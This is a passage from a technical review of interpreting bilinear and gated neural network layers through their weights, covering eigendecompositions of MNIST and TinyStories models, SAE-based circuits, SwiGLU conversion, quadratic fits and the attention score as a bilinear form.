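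Tᵣₛₜ = Σₖᵢⱼ eᵣₖ Bₖᵢⱼ fₛᵢ fₜⱼ

The entry Tᵣₛₜ measures how strongly input features s and t together drive output feature r. The array resembles the core of a Tucker decomposition, except that the analyst supplies the directions. If zₛ is the strength of input feature s, the activation of output feature r is

ReLU(Σₛₜ Tᵣₛₜ zₛ zₜ)

In the smallest language model that Pearce and colleagues studied this way, each SAE has 2,048 features, of which 30 are active at any token. Each output feature therefore has about 2.1 million possible input pairs, but only 465 contribute at a given token. The formula is exact for the SAE's reconstruction of the input, which always misses part of the original.

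If analysts have directions only for the outputs, they can find the input directions by eigendecomposition. This is the natural choice for a classifier, where each class already has an output direction. If they have no directions, they can use HOSVD.

### Eigenvectors of an image classifier

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and Fashion-MNIST contains the same number of images of clothes. Pearce and colleagues' classifier maps an image's 784 pixels linearly to 512 dimensions, passes the result through one bilinear layer, and scores the ten classes with another linear map. Each class has its own interaction matrix with 512 eigenvectors. Because the first map is linear, each eigenvector corresponds to a picture with one weight per pixel.

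These pictures have positive and negative regions. Because of the squaring, an image that overlaps only the positive regions has the same effect as one that overlaps only the negative regions, and an image that overlaps both equally has no effect.

For MNIST, the top positive eigenvector of each class usually looked like a typical example of the digit or one of its characteristic curves. For Fashion-MNIST, the top eigenvectors detected edges in particular places, such as the gap between trouser legs. Only a small fraction of the eigenvalues were large enough to matter. For the digit 5, the first two positive eigenvectors detected the horizontal top stroke at different positions, and the next two detected the bottom part. The negative eigenvectors were less intuitive but generally matched signs that the digit was not a 5, such as an upward curve in the top right.

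Although the components have no cross terms, they still need to be read together. In the classifier of *Weight-based Decomposition*, the three images that most activated the top positive eigenvector for the digit 1 were all 4s. The top negative eigenvector responded to horizontal lines in the middle of the image, which a 4 has and a 1 lacks, so their contributions probably cancel on 4s. Looking only at the positive eigenvector would suggest that the network confuses the two digits.

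The same components can help to explain single predictions. Pearce and colleagues looked at a badly drawn 5 that the network classified correctly. The positive eigenvectors for 5, 6 and 8 contributed about equally, but the output for 5 was highest because its negative eigenvectors suppressed it least. The network also misclassified a 2 as a 7 because the 2's straight, slanted strokes matched the top eigenvector for 7 better than they matched the curved shapes in the eigenvectors for 2. Pearce and colleagues concede that such explanations are generally harder for people to understand than those from other methods, though they come entirely from the weights.

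### Noise, weight decay and readable weights

The eigenvectors were much easier to interpret when the network was trained with regularization, which discourages it from memorising its training data. Without regularization, the eigenvectors put large weights on pixels near the edge of the image, where digits rarely have ink. This is a sign of overfitting, visible without running the network on test images.

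*Weight-based Decomposition* reports that adding random noise to the inputs of every layer during training removed the edge pixels and raised accuracy from 98.05% to 98.34%. Weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights during training, made the pictures smoother but reduced accuracy somewhat. With both, the network was exactly as accurate as with neither, but its eigenvectors were much cleaner. Networks with the same accuracy can therefore differ greatly in how readable their weights are, depending partly on how they were trained.

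Pearce and colleagues contradict themselves on how input noise affects the number of components. In the main text, they write that more noise lowers the rank of the spectrum. In the appendix, they measure the effective number of eigenvalues as the square of the sum of their absolute values divided by the sum of their squares, which equals n for n equal values. By this measure, noise increased the number of important eigenvectors and weight decay reduced it. The appendix is more reliable because it contains the actual measurement. Noise seems to produce more eigenvectors that are each more specialised.

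### Similarity across runs and accuracy after truncation

Eigenvectors that reflected only the random starting weights would tell us little about how networks solve the task, so Pearce and colleagues trained classifiers in six sizes, from 30 to 1,000 dimensions, five times each. They compared eigenvectors of the same rank by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The top eigenvectors of two runs had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9, and the similarity was generally higher between larger models.

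Eigenvectors agreed less between models of different sizes. *Weight-based Decomposition* matched the eigenvectors of a 300-dimensional model with their closest counterparts in a 30-dimensional one. The top eigenvectors had similarities of only 0.5 to 0.6, although matched pairs could still look alike. This matching is also more lenient than comparing eigenvectors in order.

*Preserving Bilinear Weight Spectra with a Signed and Shrunk Quadratic Activation Function* (Abohwo and Mosen, 2025) repeated the analysis on both datasets with a layer whose gate shrinks large values. The layer's eigenvectors again looked like digits and clothes. The most important eigenvectors had a similarity of about 0.95 to those of a bilinear layer, and the similarity never fell below 0.5 for the rest. Because the new gate is nonlinear, the interaction matrix no longer describes the layer exactly, so the result shows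 only that the two layers learned similar weights.

Few eigenvectors were needed to classify MNIST digits. The 300-dimensional model has 3,000 eigenvectors across its ten digits, and keeping only the 10 largest per digit, 100 in all, reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point. The later experiments gave similar results at every size, and Pearce and colleagues reported a loss of 0.01% when keeping only a handful. This is good evidence that the eigenvalues rank the eigenvectors usefully. But MNIST is an easy task, so we can't infer how many eigenvectors a harder one would need.

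### Recovering a hidden rule

People can read patterns into almost any picture, so it is useful to test the method where the right answer is known. In 2023, Stephen Casper published a challenge to work out the rule behind an MNIST classifier's labels. The network answered "true" if an image closely resembled either one particular picture of a 1 or that picture with black and white reversed, and "false" otherwise. Stefan Heimersheim and Marius Hobbhahn solved the challenge with a combination of methods, but they needed the original dataset and a hint about what to look for.

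Casper's network was not bilinear, so Pearce and colleagues could not apply their method to it and trained a bilinear network on the same task instead. They decomposed the difference between the scores for "true" and "false". One eigenvalue was large and positive, and its eigenvector looked like the hidden target image and was sufficient for the task by itself. The other eigenvalues were close to zero. The few smaller components seemed to overfit the training data and disappeared under stronger regularization.

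The experiment shows that an eigenvector can recover a rule from the weights alone, but this rule suits the method unusually well. A squared projection is large for both a pattern and its opposite, so one component can represent "similar to the target or to its reverse". A different kind of rule might have needed many components. The network also needed biases to learn how similar an image must be to count as a match. Without them, it learned other quadratic patterns that generalized poorly.

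### Adversarial masks

If an eigenvector is important to the network's computation, changing an image along it should predictably change the network's output. Pearce and colleagues tested this with adversarial masks, fixed patterns added to images to make the network predict a chosen digit. They calculated the masks from the weights, without training anything or running the network.

Adding an eigenvector itself would not work well, because eigenvectors of different digits overlap. For each eigenvector vᵢ, they instead looked for a mask mᵢ that overlaps with it and with no other eigenvector in the set:

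vᵢ · mᵢ = 1, and vⱼ · mᵢ = 0 for every other j

The pseudoinverse, which generalises the matrix inverse to non-square matrices, gives such masks directly. For example, if the eigenvectors are (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the mask for the first is (1, −0.75), because the mask's overlap with the second eigenvector is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. A mask can look quite different from its eigenvector. The mask for an eigenvector that resembled a 3, for instance, did not look like a 3.

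The masks came from sets of the top ten positive eigenvectors. On average, the masks for the top three eigenvectors of the digit 3 reduced accuracy much more than randomly shuffled versions did, and the network more often mistook other digits for a 3. This happened even in a network trained with input noise. For a network trained without noise, the researchers could build masks that changed only the outer pixels, which fewer than 1% of images use, because overfitting there was already visible in the eigenvectors.

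These results are stronger evidence than the pictures, because they show that the directions affect the network's behaviour. However, the comparison with shuffled masks is a fairly easy test, since shuffling a mask's pixels turns it into something like random noise, which the first network had learned to ignore. A smooth pattern unrelated to any eigenvector would have been a harder test.

*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) extends this kind of attack to an ordinary ReLU network by fitting linear and quadratic functions to the network and decomposing them. Removing four components of the linear fit from every input image reduced the ReLU network's accuracy to below 50%. Removing all ten reduced it to near chance, though people could still recognise the digits.

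### HOSVD and a second layer

The experiments so far started from the digit classes, but HOSVD does not need them. When Pearce and colleagues applied it to the MNIST classifier, the most important output direction separated digits with a prominent vertical line (1, 4 and 7) from those with a prominent horizontal one (mainly 5). The next most important direction separated digits by the orientation of their top stroke. Less important directions seemed to pick out particular parts of digits but were harder to describe. Pearce and colleagues judged the results no more interpretable than those for single digits, but expected HOSVD to be more useful for networks with many more classes.

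The workshop paper also decomposed a classifier with two bilinear layers. For a given digit, the method takes the eigenvectors of the second layer and uses each as an output direction for the first. The second layer usually had one prominent positive and one prominent negative eigenvalue. For the digit 6, the first-layer directions that fed the positive one included sharp strokes specific to a 6, while some that fed the negative one showed only a vague 6-like shape. *Weight-based Decomposition* hypothesizes that this helps the network reject near misses. A digit that merely resembles a 6 would match the vague shape, which counts against it, without matching enough of the sharp strokes to compensate.

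With 300 dimensions, each digit has up to 90,000 first-layer eigenvectors, and each further layer would multiply that number by 300. In *Bilinear Decomposition*, Pearce, Dooms and Rigg (2024) wrote that the approach was feasible only for shallow models, and that their work had "mostly aimed to show the interpretability" rather than to produce concrete findings.

### Reading word pairs in a one-layer language model

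The first language model in this work is a one-layer transformer with 22 million parameters, trained on TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories written by larger language models. Because the model has only one layer, the inputs to the bilinear layer come almost directly from words, and its outputs lead directly to next-word predictions. One can therefore read from the weights how a pair of words affects the prediction.

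*Weight-based Decomposition* examines how a bilinear layer helps predict quotation marks. The layer combines the current word with information about earlier words, which one attention head carries forward. Of the 100 pairs of earlier and current words that most strongly predict a quotation mark, 99 consisted of a verb of speaking, such as "say" or "shout", followed by a comma or a colon. Finding these pairs didn't require running the model on text or guessing what the directions meant, because each direction already corresponded to a word.

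Eigenvectors need more interpretation. The eigenvectors for the output "swim" initially reflected grammar that applies to any verb, so the researchers subtracted the average output direction of nine other verbs. One of the resulting eigenvectors raised the prediction of "swim" when the subject was an aquatic animal, and another lowered it when the water was rain, a puddle or a bath. The top negative eigenvector suppressed "swim" in contexts full of words about swimming, perhaps cancelling a cruder prediction made elsewhere in the model.

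The top positive eigenvector responded both to phrases such as "love to", which any verb can follow, and to text about putting on clothes, where "swim" begins "swimsuit". Eigendecomposition doesn't prevent one eigenvector from combining unrelated meanings. *Weight-based Decomposition* describes a hypothetical version of MNIST in which each digit occupies only one quarter of the image. A single eigenvector could then contain four unrelated patterns, because no image would activate two of them at once. Most words are absent from any given sentence, so a network trained on language has many opportunities to combine unrelated things this way.

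The analysts found these eigenvectors in the weights, but interpreted each one by reading the passages that activated it most strongly. They didn't need this step for images, because people can look at an eigenvector and see a digit.

### The "not good" circuit

In a deeper model, the inputs and outputs of a middle layer are no longer words. Pearce and colleagues trained a six-layer model with 33 million parameters on TinyStories and used SAEs to find features on both sides of its bilinear layers. Their main example is a small circuit in the fourth layer, which they say they cherry-picked.

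The circuit involves two output features that point in almost opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −0.975. Both are active on negations such as "not", "never" and "wasn't". The "not good" feature makes positive words such as "good" and "safe" more likely to come next, and the "not bad" feature does the same for negative words such as "bad" and "hurt". In one passage that strongly activates "not good", a mother keeps her daughter away from a ladder because it is "not safe". The passage is about danger, so the word that fits after "not" is "safe" rather than "dangerous".

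In the rewritten tensor, the strongest interactions for "not good" pair a negation feature with a feature for something bad, such as danger, worry or things breaking. Neither has much effect without the other, so the circuit works roughly like a logical "and". Features for positive sentiment have the opposite effect. (Pearce and colleagues once describe the group of bad-event features as positive, but the passages they list for it are plainly negative.)

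Two of the eigenvalues for "not good" stand out from the rest, 0.62 and −0.66. To see how they produce an "and", let s be the strength of the bad-event features and n the strength of the negation. In slightly idealised form, the bad-event features project equally onto both eigenvectors, while the negation projects onto them with opposite signs. Up to a scale factor, the two components then add up to

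0.62(s + n)² − 0.66(s − n)²

| Context | s | n | Positive component | Negative component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| something bad, no negation | 1 | 0 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| negation, neutral context | 0 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.66 | −0.04 |
| something bad, then "not" | 1 | 1 | 2.48 | 0 | 2.48 |
| something good, then "not" | −1 | 1 | 0 | −2.64 | −2.64 |

The two components nearly cancel unless both ingredients are present. In the last row, the total is strongly negative, so "not good" stays off and the opposite feature, "not bad", is presumably active.

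Multiplying out the formula gives 2.56sn − 0.04s² − 0.04n², which is almost exactly a multiple of sn. As with the layer that computes x₁x₂, the eigendecomposition splits this product into a squared sum and a squared difference. The eigenvectors stand for "bad plus not" and "bad minus not", which are not natural concepts. The circuit is easy to understand only because the SAE features had already separated sentiment from negation.

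The combined output of the two eigenvectors had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation, or 0.76 on inputs where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.76 accounts for about 58% of the variation, so the other 510 eigenvectors still make a considerable difference. Pearce and colleagues expect a similar circuit to be harder to find in a conventional MLP, but they did not look for one.

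### How many eigenvectors does a typical feature need?

Since a cherry-picked circuit may be unusual, Pearce and colleagues also measured how well a few eigenvectors approximate SAE output features in general. They used the TinyStories model and two larger models they had trained on about 32 billion tokens of web text, one with 12 layers and 162 million parameters and the other with 16 layers and 335 million. In a layer about two thirds of the way through each model, they approximated every output feature using only its top eigenvectors and compared the result with the feature's true activation.

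The average correlation was about 0.65 with a single eigenvector and rose steadily with more. With two, most features had correlations above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, however, using two eigenvectors gave correlations from 0.46 to 0.96. Results were similar for all three models, which suggests that the pattern is not peculiar to children's stories.

The calculation included only inputs on which the feature was active. Correlations were generally lower on other inputs, which Pearce and colleagues attribute to noise. Excluding those inputs is reasonable for studying what makes a feature activate strongly, but it leaves out false positives, where the few eigenvectors predict a high activation but the feature is off. An explanation of when a feature is active would also have to account for those cases.

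The result also depended heavily on the SAE. On one layer of the 335-million-parameter model, they trained five SAEs, each for twice as long as the one before, and approximated their features with two eigenvectors. In the table, "loss recovered" is how much of the model's performance remains when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the real activations.

| Relative training time | Reconstruction error | Loss recovered | Mean correlation |
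|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.60 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.61 | 0.28 |
| 4 | 0.16 | 0.65 | 0.42 |
| 8 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.59 |

Longer training barely improved the SAEs by the usual measures, but the mean correlation more than tripled. In the less trained SAEs, the features split into a group that two eigenvectors approximated well and a group that they approximated badly. The badly approximated group shrank with longer training.

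The language model's weights were identical in all five cases, so the differences come entirely from the choice of output directions. Better-trained SAEs may find directions that the layer actually uses, and these may have simple interaction matrices, which would be encouraging. If so, low rank could serve as a test of an SAE's quality. But the correlation was still rising at the end of the experiment, so nobody knows where it would level off.

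For deep models, the method is only partly weight-based. The interactions come from the weights, but the directions come from an SAE, which is trained on a dataset. If the SAE lacks a feature that the layer computes, the method will not analyze that feature. Pearce and colleagues acknowledge this dependence. They also expect perpendicular eigenvectors to be less interpretable where many eigenvalues are large, because the features a layer actually uses could then be spread over several eigenvectors. They suggest applying the sparse methods behind SAEs to the weight tensor, which would not require perpendicular directions.

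### Arithmetic, genes and game-playing agents

In *Structural Disentanglement in Bilinear MLPs via Architectural Inductive Bias*, Nema, Sharma and colleagues (2026) applied bilinear layers to a task with a more explicit structure. They trained small networks on arithmetic modulo 97, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after 96. The correct interaction matrix for each answer is known exactly, so they could compare it with what the networks had learned. They report that networks with multiplicative interactions recovered the true structure, while networks with ordinary activation functions did not.

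They also asked whether one can remove a single ability from a network without damaging the rest. Their mathematical argument follows the strength c of one component of the interaction matrix during training. If s is its correct strength, then c changes at the rate

−(a² + b²)(c − s)

where a and b measure how strongly the current weights already represent that component. No other component appears in the formula, so setting s to zero should erase one component and leave the others alone. The derivation assumes that the learned matrix already lines up with the correct one, and that training compares the two matrices directly. In practice, training compares predictions with examples, so the argument is only suggestive. In their experiments on algebraic tasks, Nema and colleagues found that they could remove abilities much more selectively from bilinear networks than from ReLU networks.

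The blog post *Bilinear MLPs for Single-Cell Analysis* proposes the same approach for data on gene activity in individual cells. Each input corresponds to a gene, so each entry of an interaction matrix refers to a pair of genes and can be interpreted directly, much as with the word pairs in the one-layer language model.

Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg (2024), in *Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability*, studied agents that learn to play simple video games by trial and error. Such agents often use convolutions, which apply the same small filter at every position of an image. A bilinear convolution applies two filters and multiplies their outputs. Its interaction matrix describes a small patch of the image, and the matrix's eigenvectors are also filters, which the researchers call eigenfilters. The bilinear agents performed about as well as a ReLU version in the four games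 tested.

In one of these games, a mouse has to find cheese in a maze. To learn how the agent represents the cheese, Oozeer and colleagues trained a probe, a linear classifier that reads the agent's activations, on 2,000 mazes with cheese at one particular position and 2,000 without cheese. The probe was about 99% accurate, but it was equally accurate on the output of the first convolution, so its success shows little about what the later layers compute. They then used the main direction in the probe's weights, which explained 30% of their variance, as the output direction for the preceding bilinear convolution. The top positive eigenfilter responded most strongly to the cheese but also to other things. The top negative one cancelled many of these other responses, and together the two filters acted as a cheese detector.

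Oozeer and colleagues also removed eigenfilters to see how many the agent needs. Each channel of their convolution is the product of two weighted sums, so its interaction matrix has at most two nonzero eigenvalues. Keeping two eigenfilters per output channel in every convolution therefore removed nothing and fully preserved the agent's performance, while with one the agent took wrong turns. A test on the agent's final bilinear layer is more informative because the interaction matrices for the agent's actions had many sizeable eigenvalues there. Keeping one eigenvector per action was still enough to solve nearly every maze.

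Even so, they found the eigenfilters very difficult to interpret from the weights alone. Looking at the game images that most activated each one usually did not help either, though a similar approach had worked for the one-layer language model. They made progress only where the probe had already given them a concept to look for.

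## Can gated layers such as SwiGLU be decomposed too?

Exact decomposition does not cover the SwiGLU layers of most current language models, so researchers have tried to remove, replace or approximate the gate.

### What the Swish gate adds

Call the two weighted sums in a hidden unit the input value, w·x, and the gate value, v·x. Since Swish(z) = z · sigmoid(z), a SwiGLU unit computes their bilinear product times one extra factor:

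(w·x) Swish(v·x) = (w·x)(v·x) · sigmoid(v·x)

The extra factor is ½ when the gate value is zero. It approaches 1 for large positive gate values, where the gate is open, and 0 for large negative ones, where the gate is closed.

| Gate value | Input value | Bilinear unit | SwiGLU unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 3.52 |
| 2 | −2 | −4 | −3.52 |
| −2 | 2 | −4 | −0.48 |
| −2 | −2 | 4 | 0.48 |

Multiplying out the whole layer now gives

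yₖ = Σᵢⱼ (Σₐ pₖₐ sₐ(x) wₐᵢ vₐⱼ) xᵢ xⱼ, with sₐ(x) = sigmoid(vₐ·x)

The bracket now contains sₐ(x) as well as weights, so each input has its own array of coefficients. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025) goes further and freezes the entire Swish output at its value for one input. The layer then becomes a linear map that is valid only for that input.

Two SwiGLU layers can have the same weight tensor and still behave differently. Suppose a unit has an input value of 4 and a gate value of −1, so it outputs 4 · Swish(−1) ≈ −1.08. Doubling the input weights w and halving the gate weights v leaves every entry of the tensor unchanged, but the output becomes 8 · Swish(−0.5) ≈ −1.51.

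The tensor still determines one thing exactly. Replacing x with −x leaves the product (w·x)(v·x) unchanged and turns sigmoid(v·x) into 1 − sigmoid(v·x). For a layer without biases, therefore,

SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) = bilinear(x)

In the table, the outputs in the first and last rows add up to 4, and those in the middle two rows add up to −4. The weight tensor determines the sum of the layer's outputs for an input and its opposite, but not how much of that sum comes from each.

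*Divine Benevolence is an x^2* (2026) explains that a gated layer with a ReLU gate is piecewise quadratic, with a separate quadratic function for each pattern of open and closed gates. Each pattern defines a region of inputs with an exact weight tensor, but, as with ordinary ReLU layers, there are far too many regions to study one by one. Swish smooths the boundaries between regions.

### Fine-tuning the gate away

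Swish belongs to a family of functions with an adjustable parameter β:

Swish_β(z) = z · sigmoid(βz)

The usual version has β = 1, and β = 1.7 approximates GELU, another common activation function. At β = 0 the sigmoid is always ½, so the function is z/2 and the layer is exactly bilinear, with the original weight tensor scaled by ½.

Pearce and colleagues used this to convert TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model originally trained on 3 trillion tokens. They lowered β steadily from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens of web text, then trained the resulting bilinear model on 280 million more. The conversion ran on one GPU and used about 0.013% as many tokens as the original training. Because the new text differed from TinyLlama's original data, they also continued to train an unmodified copy for comparison. The bilinear version's final loss was about 0.05 higher than the copy's, so it gave the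 correct next token a probability about 5% lower on average. The gap was still shrinking when training ended.

An earlier trial in *Weight-based Decomposition* suggests that the gradual schedule is unnecessary. Over 105 million tokens, setting β to 0 at the start led to the same final loss as lowering it gradually. The bilinear model reached a validation loss of 2.450 after 105 million tokens and 2.354 after 500 million, while the ordinary model had levelled off at 2.294 after 105 million.

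The tuning raises the loss only slightly, but it produces a different model. *Weight-based Decomposition* warns that it may alter knowledge and circuits unpredictably, and there is reason to take this seriously. Dam and Gopalakrishnan (2026), in *Closed Gates Leak*, found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at any given token in ten gated models, including TinyLlama. The original activation turns a gate value of −5 into −0.03, but with β at 0 it becomes −2.5. Many units that contributed almost nothing therefore start to contribute, and the other weights have to compensate.

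Pearce and colleagues report only the converted model's loss, so we don't know whether a circuit found in it would also exist in the original. *Weight-based Decomposition* recommends using the bilinear version as well as studying it. The decomposition of the MLP layers would then describe the model in use, though the model's attention layers still contain softmax.

The figure of 0.05 also comes from a single model. Dam and Gopalakrishnan made what looks like a smaller change to two others. They scaled the gate's small negative outputs down to zero over 249 million tokens of further training and left its positive outputs unchanged. This raised the loss by 0.165 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 0.341 in Llama-3.2-1B. The training set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but changing a gate can clearly raise the loss substantially.

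### Signed Quadratic Shrink

Abohwo and Mosen looked for a gate that trains better than a bilinear one but leaves similar weights. They started from a plain square, which has very small gradients for small inputs and very large ones for large inputs, and modified it to avoid both problems. The resulting gate function, Signed Quadratic Shrink (SQS), is

σ(z) = (z − c · sign(z)) / (1 + λ|z|)

with c = 0.01 and λ = 0.5 in their experiments. If we ignore the tiny c, an SQS unit computes the bilinear product divided by 1 + ½|v·x|. A gate value of 2 or −2 halves the product, and a gate value of 10 or −10 divides it by six. Unlike Swish, SQS treats positive and negative gate values alike and never closes.

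This probably helps explain why the SQS layer's eigenvectors were so similar to those of a bilinear layer. They still don't describe the SQS layer exactly, and Abohwo and Mosen did not report how much of its output the eigenvectors reproduce.

They compared the final losses of networks with five different gates:

| Gate function | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | TinyStories |
|---|---|---|---|
| none (bilinear) | 0.1431 | 0.5672 | 1.9065 |
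| ReLU | 0.1305 | 0.5322 | 1.9021 |
| SQS | 0.0834 | 0.3890 | 1.9020 |
| Swish | 0.0728 | 0.3605 | 1.9042 |
| GELU | 0.0680 | 0.3599 | 1.9061 |

The paper says at one point that SQS reached the lowest loss on the image tasks, but its figures show Swish and GELU ahead on both. SQS clearly improved on the bilinear layer in these tasks, although accuracy changed less than loss. Accuracy rose from 97.80% to 97.85% on MNIST and from 84.6% to 86.2% on Fashion-MNIST.

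The language result is weak evidence because all five losses lie within 0.005 of each other and the models had only four layers and a width of 128. SQS looks like a reasonable gate for small image classifiers, but it lacks the exactness that made bilinear layers attractive.

### Fitting a quadratic to a trained layer

One can also leave the network unchanged and approximate it with a function that does have a weight tensor. In *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, Nora Belrose and Alice Rigg derive formulas for the polynomial that best approximates a layer in average squared error, assuming the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. Among all distributions with a given mean and covariance, the Gaussian makes the fewest further assumptions.

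It also makes the calculation possible. The best linear fit to a layer f has the slope Cov[x]⁻¹Cov[f(x), x]. If x is Gaussian, every weighted sum y of its entries is Gaussian too, and a result called Stein's lemma gives

Cov(φ(y), xⱼ) = Cov(y, xⱼ) · E[φ′(y)]

where φ is the activation function, φ′ is its slope and E stands for the average. An average over hundreds of input dimensions thereby becomes an average over the single number y. For a quadratic fit, Belrose and Rigg treat each product xᵢxⱼ as an additional input and solve the same kind of problem. They show that gated layers can be handled in the same way.

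Take the SwiGLU version of the layer that computes x₁x₂, a single unit with the output x₁ · Swish(x₂). For inputs close to zero, the sigmoid factor is about ½, so the output is about ½x₁x₂. If x₁ and x₂ are independent Gaussian variables with mean 0 and variance 1, the best quadratic fit is

½x₁x₂ + 0.207x₁

where 0.207 is the average of Swish(x₂). All three functions are proportional to x₁, so it is enough to compare them at x₁ = 1:

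| x₂ | SwiGLU unit | ½x₁x₂ | Gaussian fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −5 | −0.033 | −2.5 | −2.293 |
| −1 | −0.269 | −0.5 | −0.293 |
| −0.1 | −0.048 | −0.05 | 0.157 |
| 0.1 | 0.052 | 0.05 | 0.257 |
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.5 | 0.707 |
| 5 | 4.967 | 2.5 | 2.707 |

The small-input approximation is accurate to within about 5% at ±0.1. The Gaussian fit is poor there but good at ±1, and it explains about 82% of the variance in the unit's output. At ±5 both fail badly, because no single quadratic can be nearly zero on one side and close to x₁x₂ on the other.

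The coefficient ½ holds whenever x and −x are equally likely. In that case, the rule for SwiGLU(x) + SwiGLU(−x) implies that the quadratic part of the best fit is exactly half the layer's weight tensor, and the rest of the fit is a linear map. For such inputs, one can therefore get the best quadratic description of a trained SwiGLU layer without biases by decomposing its weight tensor as if the gate were absent. How good that description is depends on the inputs. Large gate values matter in practice, since *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* reports that suppressing the positive tail of the gate in trained SwiGLU models makes them worse.

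Belrose and Rigg tested their method on an ordinary ReLU network with one hidden layer, trained on MNIST. They did not test it on a gated layer or a transformer. The quadratic fit explained more than 95% of the variance in the network's outputs. Between roughly steps 500 and 4,000 of training, the linear fit became much worse while the quadratic fit stayed about the same, so the network seems to have been learning mainly quadratic structure then.

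The 95% refers to artificial inputs, which Belrose and Rigg drew from a Gaussian mixture with the same class means and covariances as MNIST. They argue that MNIST closely resembles such a mixture. The quadratic fit also wasn't fully "closed form". An image with 784 pixels has 307,720 distinct products of two pixels, and the covariance matrix of these products has about 95 billion entries, too many for the GPU's memory. They instead calculated the solution for standard Gaussian inputs, where that matrix is diagonal, and then improved it by ordinary training on samples from the mixture.

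For language models the Gaussian assumption is riskier. *Negative Pre-Activations Differentiate Syntax* (Kong et al., 2026) studied a small group of neurons whose values before the activation function are far from Gaussian. Removing their negative values especially damaged the model's grammar. A fit that assumes Gaussian inputs could have a low average error and still miss what such neurons do. Belrose and Rigg suggest starting from the Gaussian solution and then training it on real samples, but this makes the result depend on a dataset. If even the best quadratic fits poorly, few options remain, because a cubic fit would need vastly more coefficients.

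### Reading gated neurons one at a time

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, studied trained gated neurons without constructing a tensor. They compared the gate, input and output weight vectors of every neuron in 12 models. In most neurons, the gate and input vectors were nearly perpendicular, so the typical neuron is more like the product x₁x₂ than the square x₁².

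A neuron can use two perpendicular vectors to detect the same direction. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) can both test for (1, 1), since each has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with it. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking and found several examples. It makes detection more precise, because the neuron has a strong positive output only if both tests succeed. A bilinear unit can't do this alone, since its product is just as large when both values are negative.

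They also compared the directions each neuron reads with the direction it writes. In Llama-3.2-3B, about a quarter of neurons write along a direction similar to one they read, and in some of the earlier layers about half do. When the gate is open, most of these neurons add to a direction that is already present. In all 12 models, neurons in the early and middle layers typically reinforced what they read in this way, while those in the last layers tended to subtract it.

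Such readings of the weights can be wrong about the sign. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) ran OLMo-7B on 20 million tokens and sorted each neuron's activations by the signs of its gate and input values. One neuron in the last layer writes the direction for the word "again", while its gate and input vectors both point away from "again". Its gate value was positive and its input value negative in 67.7% of cases, although the two vectors are similar enough that one would expect the values to usually have the same sign.

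The clearest pattern appeared in the 17.3% of cases where both values were negative. Among these, the neuron activated most strongly where "again" was a plausible next word, such as after "once". Swish turns the negative gate value into a small negative number, and multiplying it by the negative input value gives a positive product. The neuron therefore reinforces "again", although from the weights alone it looks like it suppresses the word. *Reader-Writer Coupling in Transformer MLPs* (Oh, Ahn and Yu, 2026) makes the same point more generally. When a gate is usually closed, its average value is negative, which can reverse the relation between reading and writing that the weights suggest.

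These small negative values add up. The outputs of neighbouring layers in language models partly cancel, and earlier researchers had suggested that the later layer filters out some of what the earlier one adds. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found a simpler cause. If a neuron's output vector resembles its input vector, the neuron amplifies what it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a little of it when the gate is closed. When they set the outputs of closed gates to zero in one layer at a time, the average cosine similarity between that layer's output and the previous layer's rose from −0.18 to −0.03 in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from −0.22 to 0.03 in Llama-3.2-1B. An analysis that treats closed gates as switched off would therefore miss most of this effect.

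Even a single weight vector can be hard to interpret. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) splits the gate vector of one neuron in Gemma-2-2B into several "channels", each associated with its own set of words. One channel concerns time, another negation, and another graphical interface programming. To test these descriptions, a second language model wrote 40 sentences that should activate each channel and 40 neutral ones. For the four channels presented, the sentences written to activate the channel produced significantly higher activations than the neutral ones. A hidden unit of a bilinear layer may be just as mixed, so removing the activation function would not by itself make the units interpretable.

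Gerstner and Schütze chose their case studies from neurons in the last layers that they expected to be interpretable, and they leave how neurons work together to future work. A bilinear layer's interaction matrix already sums all the neurons' contributions to a chosen output, but for a SwiGLU layer an analyst has to redo this sum for every input, weighting each neuron by the state of its gate.

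## How can attention be decomposed?

In an attention layer, the multiplication comes before the softmax, so ordinary trained models already contain an exact weight tensor for part of what the layer computes. The softmax limits what we can conclude from that tensor.

### The attention score as a bilinear form

Suppose a head is updating a token with vector x and scoring another token with vector y. The score is the dot product of the query W_Q x and the key W_K y:

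score = (W_Q x)·(W_K y) = xᵀMy = Σᵢⱼ Mᵢⱼ xᵢ yⱼ, with M = W_Qᵀ W_K

This is a bilinear form in x and y. Models also divide the score by the square root of the head dimension, a constant that M can absorb. The query-key matrix M resembles the interaction matrix of a bilinear layer, but x and y usually belong to different tokens, so the antisymmetric part of M, which has no effect in a bilinear layer, can change the score. For example, the score can be high when a verb attends to a noun and low when the noun attends to the verb, which is impossible if M is symmetric. The SVD is therefore the natural decomposition, because it finds separate directions for the two tokens.

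M is also better to study than W_Q and W_K. Cordonnier, Loukas and Jaggi (2020) point out in *Multi-Head Attention* that applying the same rotation to a head's queries and keys leaves every score unchanged. Two heads can therefore compute identical scores from weights that look unrelated.

A second matrix, W_O W_V, describes what the head passes on. The value matrix W_V transforms y, and the output matrix W_O maps the result back to the residual stream, so y contributes W_O W_V y multiplied by its attention weight.

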